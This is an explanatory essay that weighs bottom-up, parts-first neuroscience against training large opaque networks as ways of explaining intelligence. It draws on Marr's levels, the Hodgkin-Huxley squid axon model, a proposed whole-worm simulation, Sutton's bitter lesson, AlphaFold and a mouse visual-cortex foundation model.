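# Building up from biological parts or training opaque models: which explains intelligence better?

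## What are the two strategies, and what would count as understanding?

Neuroscientists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers both want to explain intelligence, meaning how a nervous system or a machine perceives, remembers, chooses and acts in ways that suit its circumstances. They disagree about where to begin, within each field as much as between them. Some follow a bottom-up, or mechanism-first, strategy, as the neuroscientists Edward Boyden and Konrad Körding have proposed. They measure a system's parts and how those parts interact, then try to derive the behaviour of the whole. Others use black-box learning, which means fitting a flexible model to data or to a task without specifying how it should reach its outputs, and usually without knowing at first how it does. The disagreement is partly about methods and partly about what it means to "understand" a brain.

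### A fly turns towards a light

Suppose a lamp comes on to the left of a fruit fly in a dark arena, and the fly turns left and walks towards the lamp. Two imaginary laboratories try to explain the turn.

The mapping laboratory starts with the fly's neurons, the cells that carry signals through a nervous system. The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. When its voltage rises far enough, a typical neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels along the cell. Neurons meet at synapses, junctions where one cell usually releases molecules that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the next cell's voltage. The laboratory slices the brain, photographs the slices under an electron microscope and traces the cells from slice to slice. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.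 The team then writes equations for each neuron, connects them according to the map, switches on a simulated lamp and checks whether the neurons that steer the legs fire more on one side than the other.

A map is static, so researchers need two more tools. Calcium imaging uses a protein that glows brighter as calcium rises inside an active neuron, so a microscope can film many neurons at once, though more slowly than they spike. In optogenetic stimulation, researchers give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then switch those neurons on with a flash of light. Related proteins let light switch neurons off.

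The training laboratory films the neurons and turns of many flies, with the lamp in many positions, and uses the recordings to train an artificial network. The network is a program made of simple units, each of which adds up its inputs, weighted by adjustable numbers called parameters, and passes on a result. A large network has billions of parameters. A training program sets them by repeated correction. It compares the network's output with the recordings, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats the process. The trained network predicts from the lamp's position what the neurons and the fly will do. The laboratory could also skip the recordings and train a network on the task itself, steering a simulated body towards a simulated lamp.

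"Black box" is a slightly odd name for a trained network. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, points out that every parameter and activity in such a network can be inspected, and that its owners know exactly which mathematical function it computes. People still feel that something is missing, so the name must refer to some further question that this information doesn't answer.

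### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can ask such questions. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves. For the fly, the problem is which turn will bring the lamp straight ahead. The algorithmic level concerns the steps the system takes and the format of the information it uses. The fly might compare the brightness at its two eyes and turn to the brighter side, or it might keep a running estimate of its heading and subtract that from the direction of the lamp. The implementation level concerns which physical parts carry out the steps. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, these are three descriptions of the same mechanism.

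Knowing what a system computes does not tell us which algorithm it uses. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) give a toy example in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* A small network has to sort four points into two classes. No straight line can separate the classes using the first two coordinates, but a third coordinate separates them by some margin. When the margin is wide, the trained network uses the third coordinate and needs only two units to represent all four points. When the margin is narrow, it uses a separate unit for each point. Both networks sort the points correctly, so one has to look inside them to tell which algorithm each uses.

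Marr thought researchers could study the computation independently of the hardware. Others, including the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, hold that lower-level mechanisms bear on whether a computational explanation is good. The mapping laboratory starts with the implementation and hopes to infer the algorithm from the wiring. The training laboratory specifies the computation, or provides a record of its results, and obtains an algorithm that nobody wrote.

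### What a mechanism is

Both laboratories would probably say they want the mechanism of the turn. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms, in a formulation much used by philosophers of science, as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end state. The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do. If nobody can name the activity that links one stage to the next, the explanation is incomplete at that point.

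Their worked example is the jump in voltage when a spike reaches the end of a neuron. Channels in the cell's membrane contain a corkscrew-shaped stretch of protein with positive charges. The approaching spike repels those charges, the corkscrew rotates, and a pore opens. Hairpin-shaped pieces of the protein then swing into the pore, where their charges let sodium through and keep other ions out. Sodium rushes in, and the inside of the cell goes from negative to positive, peaking at around +50 millivolts.

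That explanation stops at molecules because neurobiologists mostly have no reason to go further down. Machamer and colleagues call this "bottoming out" and say it depends on a field and its interests. This matters for a bottom-up strategy because someone has to decide whether the bottom is the ion channel, the whole neuron or the synapse on a map. A connectome, or wiring diagram, is also not a mechanism on this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) lists mere spatial arrangements, such as a jigsaw puzzle, among the things that are not mechanisms. A connectome is more informative than a jigsaw because synapses are places where one cell acts on another, but it doesn't specify what the action is or how strong it is.

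In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver distinguishes explaining a system from merely reproducing its inputs and outputs. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the spike in the giant nerve fibre of the squid. The equations fit many features of many neurons in many species, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained the spike. In Craver's view, they had an accurate summary of the phenomenon but only a sketch of the mechanism, and later work on the underlying parts turned that sketch into an explanation. Craver also separates "how-possibly" models, which describe parts that could produce a behaviour, from "how-actually" models, which describe the parts that do. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people do not multiply that way.

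"Bottom-up" describes the order of work, while "mechanistic" describes the kind of account researchers hope to finish with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the search for a mechanism typically begins at the top: researchers give a provisional description of the phenomenon, break it into sub-functions, and then look for parts that perform them. Experiments also run in both directions. *Taxonomies of Experiment II* (2009), a blog summary of Craver's book *Explaining the Brain*, classes interference and stimulation as bottom-up, because the experimenter changes a part and watches the whole. It classes activation as top-down, because the experimenter sets the whole system to a task and watches the parts. The mapping laboratory works bottom-up when it silences a neuron and top-down when it films the brain of a fly that has just seen the lamp, and it can hardly do without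 either kind of experiment.

A trained network can also lead to a mechanism. Whittington and Dorrell cite networks trained to track position or heading by adding up their own movements. These networks develop a continuous attractor, the same kind of circuit that experimenters have found in the central complex of the fly's brain. In the heading version, neurons behave as if they stood in a ring, and a bump of activity moves round the ring as the animal turns. This is a top-down route to a mechanism that exists in the fly, but researchers needed measurements from the fly to recognise the match.

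The history of protein synthesis suggests that such meetings are ordinary. According to Machamer and colleagues, in the early 1950s the biochemist Paul Zamecnik's scheme covered the energy supply and the site of assembly but had no step to put the amino acids in order. The molecular biologist James Watson proposed an ordering step, but he wrongly thought that amino acids dropped into differently shaped holes in RNA. The finished mechanism needed pieces from both fields.

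### Four tests of understanding

Thompson observes that disputes over AI models in neuroscience are about what counts as progress, and that settling them requires naming a goal. The two camps appeal mostly to four goals, each of which gives a test: predicting new data, predicting what happens when the system is perturbed, producing a compact theory that a person can reason with, and building a working system.

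Prediction of new data is the easiest to score. The training laboratory holds back some recordings and checks the network against them. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes how neuroscientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this for vision. They recorded monkeys' brain responses to images, used part of the data to fit a mapping from a network's output to those responses, and tested the mapping on the rest. Critics complain that a high score can leave the original question where it was. Thompson's example is a network trained to classify natural sounds, whose inner features predict activity in the auditory brain better than the best hand-designed model does. The researchers wanted to know which features of sound the brain uses, and they now have two systems they cannot explain. (Whether accuracy has to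 cost explanation is a dispute of its own.)

A perturbation is a deliberate change to one part, such as silencing a neuron, to see what happens. Craver, drawing on the philosopher James Woodward, holds that an explanation should answer questions about what would happen if things were different. As an example of prediction without such an explanation, he describes Daniel Povinelli's experiment with chimpanzees, which had to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick without dropping it into a trap in the tube's floor. Three of seven learned to do so, apparently by following a rule of inserting the stick at the end farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept following the rule. If this reading is right, they could predict what would work in one set-up without understanding why it worked.

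Perturbation also catches the mistake of inferring a unit's role from recordings of its activity alone. The Transmitter reports that the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay and her colleagues found units in an image-trained network that responded only to particular objects. When the team traced the flow of information, they found that these units had no bearing on the network's overall ability to identify things, even though their responses suggested that the network used them to recognise those objects.

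To predict what happens when an experimenter silences one cell in the fly, a model needs a component that represents that cell and connections that represent its causal effects. A simulation built on a connectome has these by construction, but a network trained only to map lamp positions onto turns has no component that corresponds to the cell. The training laboratory can narrow the gap by training on recordings of individual cells, including some from flies with silenced neurons, but then it has to do many of the mapping laboratory's experiments.

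Compression means replacing many observations with a short theory from which people can derive them. Thompson attributes the demand for compression to Timothy Lillicrap and Körding, who argue that any meaningful understanding of a neural network must fit into an amount of information a person can take in, such as a textbook, because nobody can think about 100 trillion synapses at once. This demand is hard for both laboratories to meet. A complete simulation of the fly could be about as hard to think with as a trained network, and Craver concedes that an ideally complete description of a mechanism would be useless to people as a source of insight.

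Thompson doesn't rely too heavily on this test, because what one generation finds unintelligible can become routine for the next, and the true explanation may just be complicated. One could add that a theory can be short, clear and false. Watson's idea that holes in RNA put amino acids in order was easy to picture and worked on paper. But later evidence indicated that the RNA in ribosomes, where proteins are assembled, varies too little between species to account for their very different proteins.

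By the engineer's test, anyone who understands how an animal flies towards a lamp should be able to build a machine that does the same. Building quickly exposes vague explanations, because a machine with a missing step does not run. But a machine that runs does not necessarily work the way the animal does. Craver mentions a tic-tac-toe player made of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that plays competently but does not explain how people play.

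A model can do well on one of the four tests and badly on another because the tests favour different properties. A model can predict new data from any regularity that holds in the conditions sampled, causal or not. It does better under perturbation when its parts correspond to the system's parts, whatever its size. Compression requires leaving things out, and every omission risks some accuracy. Thompson repeats an old joke that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. The second cat would do very well on prediction and perturbation but would compress nothing. A trained network may do well on new data and on building and still fail when an experimenter silences a neuron. A two-line theory of the fly (turn towards the brighter eye) might pass several perturbation tests but miss most of the variation between one turn and the next.

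### Explaining brains and explaining intelligence

Asking which strategy "outperforms" the other conflates two questions: which better explains brains, and which better explains intelligence in general.

Explaining a brain ultimately requires a how-actually model. A network that steers towards lamps by steps no fly uses does not explain how the fly steers, however well the network performs. The standard is different for intelligence in general. Craver grants how-possibly models a modest role in laying out the space of possible mechanisms. Someone who asks what any intelligent system must have in common wants to know that space, so every working machine counts as evidence, even if it resembles no animal. The Transmitter notes that language models, for example, pass signals forward from input to output, whereas neuroscientists think the brain's language areas are full of feedback loops. The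 models' fluency therefore shows that a system can produce language without such loops, but leaves open how people produce it. Similarly, a full account of the fly's turn could be a major achievement for neuroscience and still leave open which features of the turn any light-seeking system would need.

A finding about one question sometimes helps answer the other. The psychologist Katharina Dobs and her colleagues trained a network to categorise foods, expecting no specialised food units because nobody had reported a specialised food area in the visual cortex. The units appeared anyway, and other teams have since found such areas in the human brain. If the demands of a task regularly lead brains and machines to the same arrangement, studying either one is a way of studying both. Whittington and Dorrell's thesis is close to this, with a few biological constraints added. They admit that it is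 far from proven, particularly in vision, where researchers often cannot say what the task is.

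## What is the argument for starting from biological parts?

Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, argue that neuroscientists could do for brains what physicists and engineers did for silicon. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Mature sciences design from known parts. Engineers who know how electrons or steel beams behave can simulate a microchip or a bridge before anyone builds it.
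2. Neuroscientists mostly work from the top down. They observe an effect, propose a hypothesis about it and test that hypothesis in isolation.
3. The space of hypotheses is enormous, because a brain has hundreds of regions, thousands of cell types and perhaps millions of types of molecule. Almost every hypothesis in a space that large is wrong, and a correct one reveals only a few of the mechanisms at work.
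4. Neuroscientists would therefore do better to measure the parts and their interactions, which Boyden and Körding call "ground truth", and simulate upward from there.

They cite two celebrated discoveries as evidence of slow progress. One is that some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular angle. The other is long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses after intense use. They say neither made the next discovery much easier, whereas the microchip led to the personal computer and then to the internet.

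The claim about the hypothesis space is the weakest of the four. It would be decisive if researchers picked hypotheses at random, but they usually base them on earlier results, and a wrong hypothesis that makes a definite prediction can be valuable. The conclusion also depends on two assumptions missing from the list. The behaviour of the whole must follow from measurements of the parts, and people must be able to make enough of those measurements. Boyden and Körding point to small systems where bottom-up work has succeeded, including the squid's giant axon and a circuit that drives the crab's stomach.

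### The squid's giant axon

An axon is the long fibre that carries spikes away from a neuron's body. The squid's giant axon can be nearly half a millimetre wide, so physiologists could push an electrode along the inside.

Physiologists had a partial list of parts long before they had a working model of the nerve impulse. According to *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers* (Brown, 2022), the physiologist Julius Bernstein proposed in 1902 that a resting nerve membrane lets only potassium through. He thought that an active membrane loses this selectivity and the voltage across it goes to zero. Bernstein gave sodium no role, but in 1949 Alan Hodgkin and Bernard Katz showed that an axon in sodium-free seawater produces no spike.

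Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, then treated a patch of membrane as an electrical circuit. In modern notation their equation is:

C dV/dt = I − gₙₐ m³h (V − Eₙₐ) − gₖ n⁴ (V − Eₖ) − gₗ (V − Eₗ)

V is the voltage inside the axon relative to the outside, and dV/dt is how fast it is changing. C is the membrane's capacitance, meaning how much charge it takes to change V by a given amount. I is the current that an experimenter injects or that a neighbouring stretch of axon supplies. The other three terms are the currents that flow through the membrane, carried by sodium, by potassium and by a small "leak" of chloride and other ions. (Hodgkin and Huxley used the opposite sign for voltage, which is why Brown has reissued their papers in the modern convention.)

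Each of these currents is a conductance multiplied by a driving force. The constants gₙₐ and gₖ are the membrane's maximum conductances for sodium and potassium, and gₗ is the fixed conductance of the leak. Each E is the voltage at which that ion has no net flow. Eₙₐ is far above the resting voltage because sodium is scarce inside the axon, and Eₖ is a little below it because potassium is plentiful there.

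The letters m, h and n stand for numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each maximum is available at a given moment. When V rises, m rises quickly and opens the path for sodium, h falls more slowly and closes that path again, and n rises slowly and opens the path for potassium. All three obey a rule of the same form, which for n is:

dn/dt = αₙ(1 − n) − βₙn

Here αₙ and βₙ are rates that depend only on the present voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley pictured potassium crossing the membrane wherever four charged particles had moved into place. If n is the chance that one particle is in place, n⁴ is the chance that all four are. For sodium, three particles must be in place and a fourth, blocking particle out of the way, which gives m³h.

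In a resting axon at 6 °C, n is about 0.3, so the potassium conductance is only about 1% of its maximum, and the sodium conductance is very small. A brief shock that raises V by 15 millivolts starts a spike. The rise increases m, sodium flows in, and its positive charge raises V further, which increases m again. This feedback lifts V by roughly 100 millivolts within a few milliseconds. By then h is falling and n is rising. The sodium path closes, potassium flows out, and V drops. It falls slightly below its resting value because the potassium path is slow to close. A second shock at this point produces a weak spike or none, because h is still low and n is still high. From rest, a shock that raises V by less than about 6 millivolts also fails to produce a spike, because too little sodium enters to outweigh the ions carrying charge the other way.

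Hodgkin and Huxley got these numbers from voltage-clamp experiments, not by watching spikes. A voltage clamp is an electronic circuit that supplies whatever current is needed to hold V at a chosen value. Holding V constant breaks the feedback loop, and the current from the clamp then shows how much current the ions are carrying. They separated the sodium current from the potassium current by varying the sodium in the bath. They measured the time course of each conductance at a series of fixed voltages, along with the capacitance and the balance voltages.

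Hodgkin and Huxley fitted the rest of the model to their data. They chose the fourth power for potassium because its conductance starts to rise only after a delay. A fifth or sixth power might have matched the delay better, but they decided the improvement was not worth the extra complication. They also chose the formulas that relate α and β to voltage, and said they picked the one for αₙ partly because it was among the simplest that fitted.

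After that, Hodgkin and Huxley adjusted nothing. They solved the equations for a whole axon and obtained the shape of the spike, its threshold and the recovery period after it. To find the spike's speed, they had to guess a value, work through the calculation step by step, check whether V went towards plus or minus infinity, and guess again. This gave 18.8 metres per second, about 11% below the 21.2 they measured in the same axon, although they had not used any travelling spike in the fitting. The calculated spike also had too sharp a peak, and too much potassium crossed the membrane during each impulse, which they could not satisfactorily explain.

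This is good evidence that the behaviour of a whole can follow from measurements of its parts. The parts, however, were patches of membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley saw "little hope" of calculating the conductances from first principles, and Brown notes that they didn't know about ion channels. This is partly why they denied having explained the spike and warned that quite different equations would probably have worked as well. So their work shows that one can simulate a whole from well-measured parts without knowing what the parts are made of. That supports building a brain model from measured neurons, but it doesn't show that the model must start from molecules.

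Hodgkin and Huxley, whose work is the best example of bottom-up success, also used hypotheses. They first thought that sodium crosses the membrane attached to a negatively charged carrier. If that were right, a large outward current should have come before the inward one, so they knew what to look for in their recordings. They found no sign of it, dropped the detailed mechanism, and went on to a better idea.

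### From one axon to a whole worm

Boyden and Körding want to begin with *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists already have its connectome, records of which genes its cells use, and recordings of its neurons during stimulation. But these datasets are too small for a whole-worm model, and they come from different worms, so nobody can relate the molecules, wiring and activity of a single animal.

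An earlier proposal, *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Boyden, Körding and colleagues, 2023), gives many of the practical details, including what such a project would measure and roughly how much data it would need. The two plans overlap enough to discuss together.

To map the worm's molecules and wiring, researchers preserve the animal and apply expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that a light microscope can separate structures that were too close together. They trace the neurons and synapses and label the proteins at each place. Boyden and Körding recognise that an image does not show what a molecule does, and suggest working that out with software of the kind that predicts protein structures, or by switching proteins on with light and watching the effect. The result would be a biophysical model of each neuron based on cable equations, which include Hodgkin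 and Huxley's equation for the travelling spike.

**Stimulation and recording.** The experimenters switch on a neuron and record what all the others do. The worm has to be alive for this, so in any one animal it comes before the mapping. Haspel and colleagues propose engineering worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of making a light-sensitive activator. A flash over the whole body would then stimulate one, two or three random neurons in most animals and none in 10–15% of them, which would serve as controls. Ten paralysed worms would lie side by side under a microscope that scans them about ten times a second, and coloured markers would let software identify each neuron.

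Stimulation matters because the activity of two neurons can rise and fall together when a third drives them both, and passive recordings may not reveal that shared cause. Haspel and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated network of 100 neurons. Longer recordings improved their predictions somewhat, but artificial perturbations improved them greatly.

**Fitted input-output functions.** A program learns a rule for each neuron and muscle cell that computes the cell's output from the recent activity of its inputs. Haspel and colleagues suggest learning these rules with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The rule inside each cell could then be as opaque as any other trained network, so this approach would differ from training an opaque model mainly in that the connections between cells could be inspected and each cell in the model would correspond to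 a cell in the worm.

**A simulated worm.** The researchers combine all the fitted functions and connect them to a simulated body in a simulated environment. The body is necessary because each muscle contraction changes what the worm senses next. The finished model should crawl, turn, feed, lay eggs and defecate. Haspel and colleagues leave out learning, which takes longer than the few minutes each recording lasts.

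To test a model worm, Boyden and Körding would delete an ion channel or stimulate a neuron in it, then compare the result with a real worm given the same treatment. Haspel and colleagues also require that a thousand simulated worms differ from one another about as much as a thousand real ones do. Deleting a channel and stimulating a neuron test different parts of the plan. A fitted input-output function contains no ion channels, so only a model built up from molecules can be tested by deleting one. The squid axon offers less support for building such a model of every cell.

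The amount of data needed seems manageable. Haspel and colleagues estimate that one automated set-up could test about 50,000 worms a year. There are roughly 90,000 possible pairs of a stimulated and a recorded neuron, but one stimulation covers many pairs because the microscope records every neuron at once. Using simplified models, they estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that they would need about 900,000 seconds of recording, or 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. That is 250 hours, although they give it as 250 days.

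They are too optimistic about how much of the worm's behaviour this would sample. They say the method can cover all combinations of a neuron's inputs, but a neuron with 20 input cells has more than a million combinations of on and off, even ignoring timing. The fitted functions would have to generalise from a small share of these, as trained networks usually do.

The OpenWorm project made an earlier attempt to simulate the worm, combining the connectome with the physics of swimming, the properties of muscle and a partial inventory of ion channels. Haspel and colleagues praise the project but say that a lack of data limited it all along, since nobody had run experiments designed to supply what a simulation needs. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes OpenWorm as proof that the approach fails, but it also means that the case for the new plan depends on experiments still to be done. The worm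 experiments so far suggest that synaptic wiring alone predicts activity poorly.

### How far does the microchip analogy hold?

Boyden and Körding want to simulate a brain from its neurons up, as engineers can simulate a microprocessor from its transistors up. They acknowledge that transistors come in few types, while neurons have many parameters. They say neuroscience therefore needs technology to measure those parameters, and that much of this technology already exists for the worm.

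For 302 neurons that answer is plausible. It is much weaker for a human brain, where a cortical neuron has around 10,000 inputs. Haspel and colleagues concede that finding the input-output functions of such neurons by stimulation seems infeasible. They hope researchers can instead learn from the worm how to predict what a neuron does from a map of its wiring and molecules, so that maps alone might be enough in larger animals. Nobody knows whether a rule learned on worms would carry over. Most worm neurons do not fire the millisecond spikes that Hodgkin and Huxley described and that mammalian brains depend on.

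Chips and brains also differ in how they came to be organised, and more measurement would not remove that difference. The designers of a chip decide what it should do, divide the job among adders and memories, and use transistors as switches whose small variations hardly matter. An engineer who understands the adder can ignore the transistors. Nobody designed the worm this way. Its neurons influence one another through synapses, but also through direct electrical contacts, chemicals that drift outside the synapses and even the changing shape of the body. Wiring also varies somewhat from one worm to another. The contrast is not absolute, since Haspel and colleagues mention that manufacturers built some older chips to resist reverse engineering, although those manufacturers still had the plans.

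In Boyden and Körding's own example, then, engineers needed more than knowledge of parts. Quantum mechanics explained how a transistor could switch, but nobody could have derived the layout of a microprocessor from it. Engineers started from a task and looked for an arrangement of switches that would do it. Physics made that search far more reliable because they could use it to predict what each arrangement would do. A brain researcher with a perfect list of parts is in the opposite position, with an arrangement but no description of the task it performs.

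There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that complete data would automatically bring understanding. Körding had helped to show that neuroscience's usual methods reveal little about a microprocessor. Partly in response, Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, gave a formal definition of reverse engineering, motivated by experiments that intervene in a circuit to change what it does. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can solve it for every possible system. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding non-trivial questions about what an arbitrary computer program does. The result doesn't rule out reverse engineering the worm, which is one particular system, and Gurushankar and Grover also describe standard systems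 that people can reverse engineer. But researchers may need to know something about what kind of system the worm is before their measurements become useful.

Whittington and Dorrell draw a different lesson from silicon. Manufacturers "dope" silicon with impurities to change how it conducts. Doping is vital to a chip but doesn't restrict which algorithms it can run, whereas finite memory does. Whittington and Dorrell suggest sorting biological details in the same way, into those that merely serve an algorithm and those that constrain it. For instance, having several kinds of ion channel with overlapping roles helps a neuron behave steadily as the temperature changes, which would be useful whatever the neuron was computing. If most molecular details are like this, a programme that measures all of them will put a great deal of effort into details that don't help to identify the algorithm.

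### Does behaviour have to come first?

Some neuroscientists object to starting with the parts. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), John Krakauer and colleagues argue that careful study of behaviour should generally come before study of the neurons behind it. Experiments on circuits can show that a neuron has a causal role, but to know what that role is, researchers need a good account of what the animal is doing and which sub-tasks that involves. Marr had similarly argued that nobody will understand bird flight by studying only feathers, because the shape of a feather makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

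The worm plan partly meets this objection. Haspel and colleagues want detailed measurements of posture and movement, and they would judge the simulation by whether it behaves like a worm. They treat prediction as only a first step, and eventually aim to translate the simulated activity into concepts such as decision-making, memory and attention. But those concepts come from the study of behaviour. Even if a simulation reproduced every neuron's activity while a worm chose between two patches of food, someone would still have to define a choice before looking for one in the data. So the simulation could still be a tool for experiments and prediction, but the objection undermines the hope that one could build it first and find the explanation in it later.

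Starting from behaviour also has problems. Whittington and Dorrell call an understanding of task and behaviour "critical but not enough". This top-down approach has worked best on simple, well-defined tasks, such as tracking a heading. Language and vision have no task description precise enough to suggest an algorithm. Even a precise description can leave the algorithm open, as it does for sorting four points and for modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. A network trained to do modular arithmetic turned the numbers into waves and combined those, which is not how people are taught to do such sums.

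Whittington and Dorrell would add simple biological constraints, such as that a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero and that spikes and strong connections use energy. When pressed, they guess that ion channels, dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs) and signalling inside the cell do little to determine the algorithm in most of the cases known so far. Boyden and Körding's molecular maps would help to model these details. The worm programme could test this guess. If a simulation made of fitted neurons predicts the effects of new stimulations as well as one built up from molecules, the molecular detail adds little to an account of what the worm computes, though anyone using the model to screen drugs would still need it.

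## What is the argument for training large models first?

Boyden and Körding would replace guesses about the brain with measurements of its parts. Another group of researchers is also impatient with one-off hypotheses but would measure the parts later. They want to record neural activity from many animals in many situations, train one large network to predict it, and look for explanations once the predictions are good. Much of their confidence comes from AI, where general methods and a lot of computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that relied on experts' knowledge.

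### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known account of that history is by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from reward. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that exploit computation eventually prove the most effective, by a large margin. He attributes this mostly to the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades but changes little during a typical research project. Researchers who want results within those few years build in their knowledge of the problem, which helps for a while. Then computers become far more powerful, and methods that can use the extra power overtake those with more built-in knowledge.

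The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 depended on a massive search through possible moves. This dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Early vision programs looked for edges and cylinders, whereas modern networks have little built in beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image.

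Sutton also thinks the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". His advice is almost the opposite of asking for compression. He thinks researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, and should build only methods that let a system discover such things for itself.

His evidence, however, is about how to build capable systems, which is only one of the four tests of understanding. It doesn't show that the winning systems can't be explained. The 1997 chess program is fairly easy to explain. It looked ahead through a huge number of positions and scored them. Large trained networks, which neuroscientists would be borrowing, are much harder to explain.

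### From games to neural recordings

The Transmitter's 2025 article *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity* applies Sutton's argument to neuroscience. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal is doing and what it has learned. The activity is also noisy, nonlinear (doubling the stimulus need not double the response) and high-dimensional (it takes many numbers to describe the activity of a population of neurons at one moment).

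A controlled experiment tries to hold most of these influences constant, but cannot control them all. A small model fitted to the results may describe the neurons only under the conditions of that experiment. If every laboratory fits its own small model to its own task, the field ends up with many models that do not generalise or fit together. The essay proposes training large models on many species, brain regions and tasks. It says there is no evident reason why neural data should be an exception to the trend in AI.

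One reason for caution is that neural recordings do not get cheaper as fast as computation does. A Go program can generate millions of practice games by playing itself. Collecting neural data requires an animal, an instrument and someone to run the experiment, and each session ends when the animal loses interest or the recording drifts. The bitter-lesson essay recognises much of this. It says too much data stays on individual laboratories' hard drives and calls for shared archives, pooled computing and professional engineers, but it does not say who should pay for the archives.

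Even language models, the most famous products of scale, are a disputed example of the bitter lesson. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) suggests that they work because of the scale of human data as well as computation. It quotes Sutton saying in September 2025 that they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". People had already written the text for their own reasons before anyone trained a model on it, whereas neuroscientists have no comparable supply of brain recordings.

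### AlphaFold as a precedent

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's network for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, is the precedent that neuroscientists cite most hopefully. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, note that half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work. AlphaFold is a difficult case for anyone who insists on starting from parts, because scientists know far more about atoms and the forces between them than about neurons, yet training on examples succeeded where decades of other modelling had made little progress.

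Proteins, however, were unusually well suited to this approach. The input is always a sequence of amino acids and the output is always the positions of atoms, and for many proteins the sequence largely determines the structure. Experimenters had worked out the structures of around 100,000 different proteins and deposited them in a public archive in a common format. Biologists also had huge collections of sequences from related species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, they often change together as the protein evolves, so related sequences contain clues about which positions lie close together. Researchers could also compare their methods in a regular blind contest, using structures that experimenters had solved but not yet published.

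Neuroscience has no single problem like predicting protein structure. Laboratories record different species and brain regions, with different instruments, during different tasks, and the same neuron responds differently to repeats of the same stimulus. There is also no archive of explained circuits, so a network can train on recorded neural activity but not on correct explanations of what the neurons were computing. AlphaFold's success also didn't come from general methods alone, since its designers built a good deal of knowledge about geometry and evolution into the network.

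AlphaFold gives the final structure of a protein, which is often what a drug designer needs, but it doesn't explain how the chain folds. In *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, Zador (2026) says that AlphaFold contains no explanatory model that a person could learn and reason from. Serre and Pavlick expect neural models to be useful in a similar way, for example in brain stimulation that adapts to a patient with Parkinson's disease. Someone who wants to know how a brain works also needs an explanation.

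### How a neural foundation model works

A neural foundation model is a large network trained on recordings from many animals or sessions to predict neural activity. Researchers first train it on the pooled recordings, then adapt it to a new animal with much less data. The mouse model in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) is an example.

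The mice stood on a treadmill with their heads held still and watched natural videos while Wang and colleagues used calcium imaging to record excitatory neurons in the visual cortex. The full study covered about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice. The team trained the shared part of the network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight of those mice.

The network has four modules. One uses eye tracking to work out what the mouse could see. Another takes in running speed and pupil size, which reflect how active and attentive the mouse is. Both feed a large core, which turns the video and the behaviour into a set of features that change over time. Finally, a readout assigns each neuron a position in the visual field and 512 weights, one for each feature at that position, and predicts the neuron's activity from the weighted sum of those features.

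For a new mouse, the researchers froze the core and fitted only the other three modules, using between 4 and 76 minutes of video. They compared the result with a control network that had the same design but learned everything, core included, from that one mouse. (Serre and Pavlick group the mouse model with networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of their input, but it learned from pairs of videos and recorded responses.)

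To score a network, they showed the mice new videos and correlated the predicted responses with the recorded ones. A neuron's response varies between repeats of the same video, so they divided the correlation by an estimate of the highest one a perfect model could reach. If that maximum is 0.5, a model that reaches 0.35 scores 0.7.

On recordings from an earlier study, the new design scored 25–46% higher than the previous best model before any pooling across mice. Pooling then reduced the data needed to model new mice. With the frozen core, models of four new mice reached a median score of 0.65 using less than 30 minutes of video from each mouse, whereas the controls needed more than an hour.

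Earlier models trained on natural videos had done poorly on artificial patterns, the kind of failure to generalise raised as a concern in the bitter-lesson essay. Wang and colleagues also tested their models on moving stripes, flashing dots, drifting noise and still photographs, which no part of the network had been trained on. The pooled models did better than the controls on all of them. On patches of drifting stripes, they scored above 0.55 after 16 minutes of video from the new mouse, while the controls again needed more than an hour.

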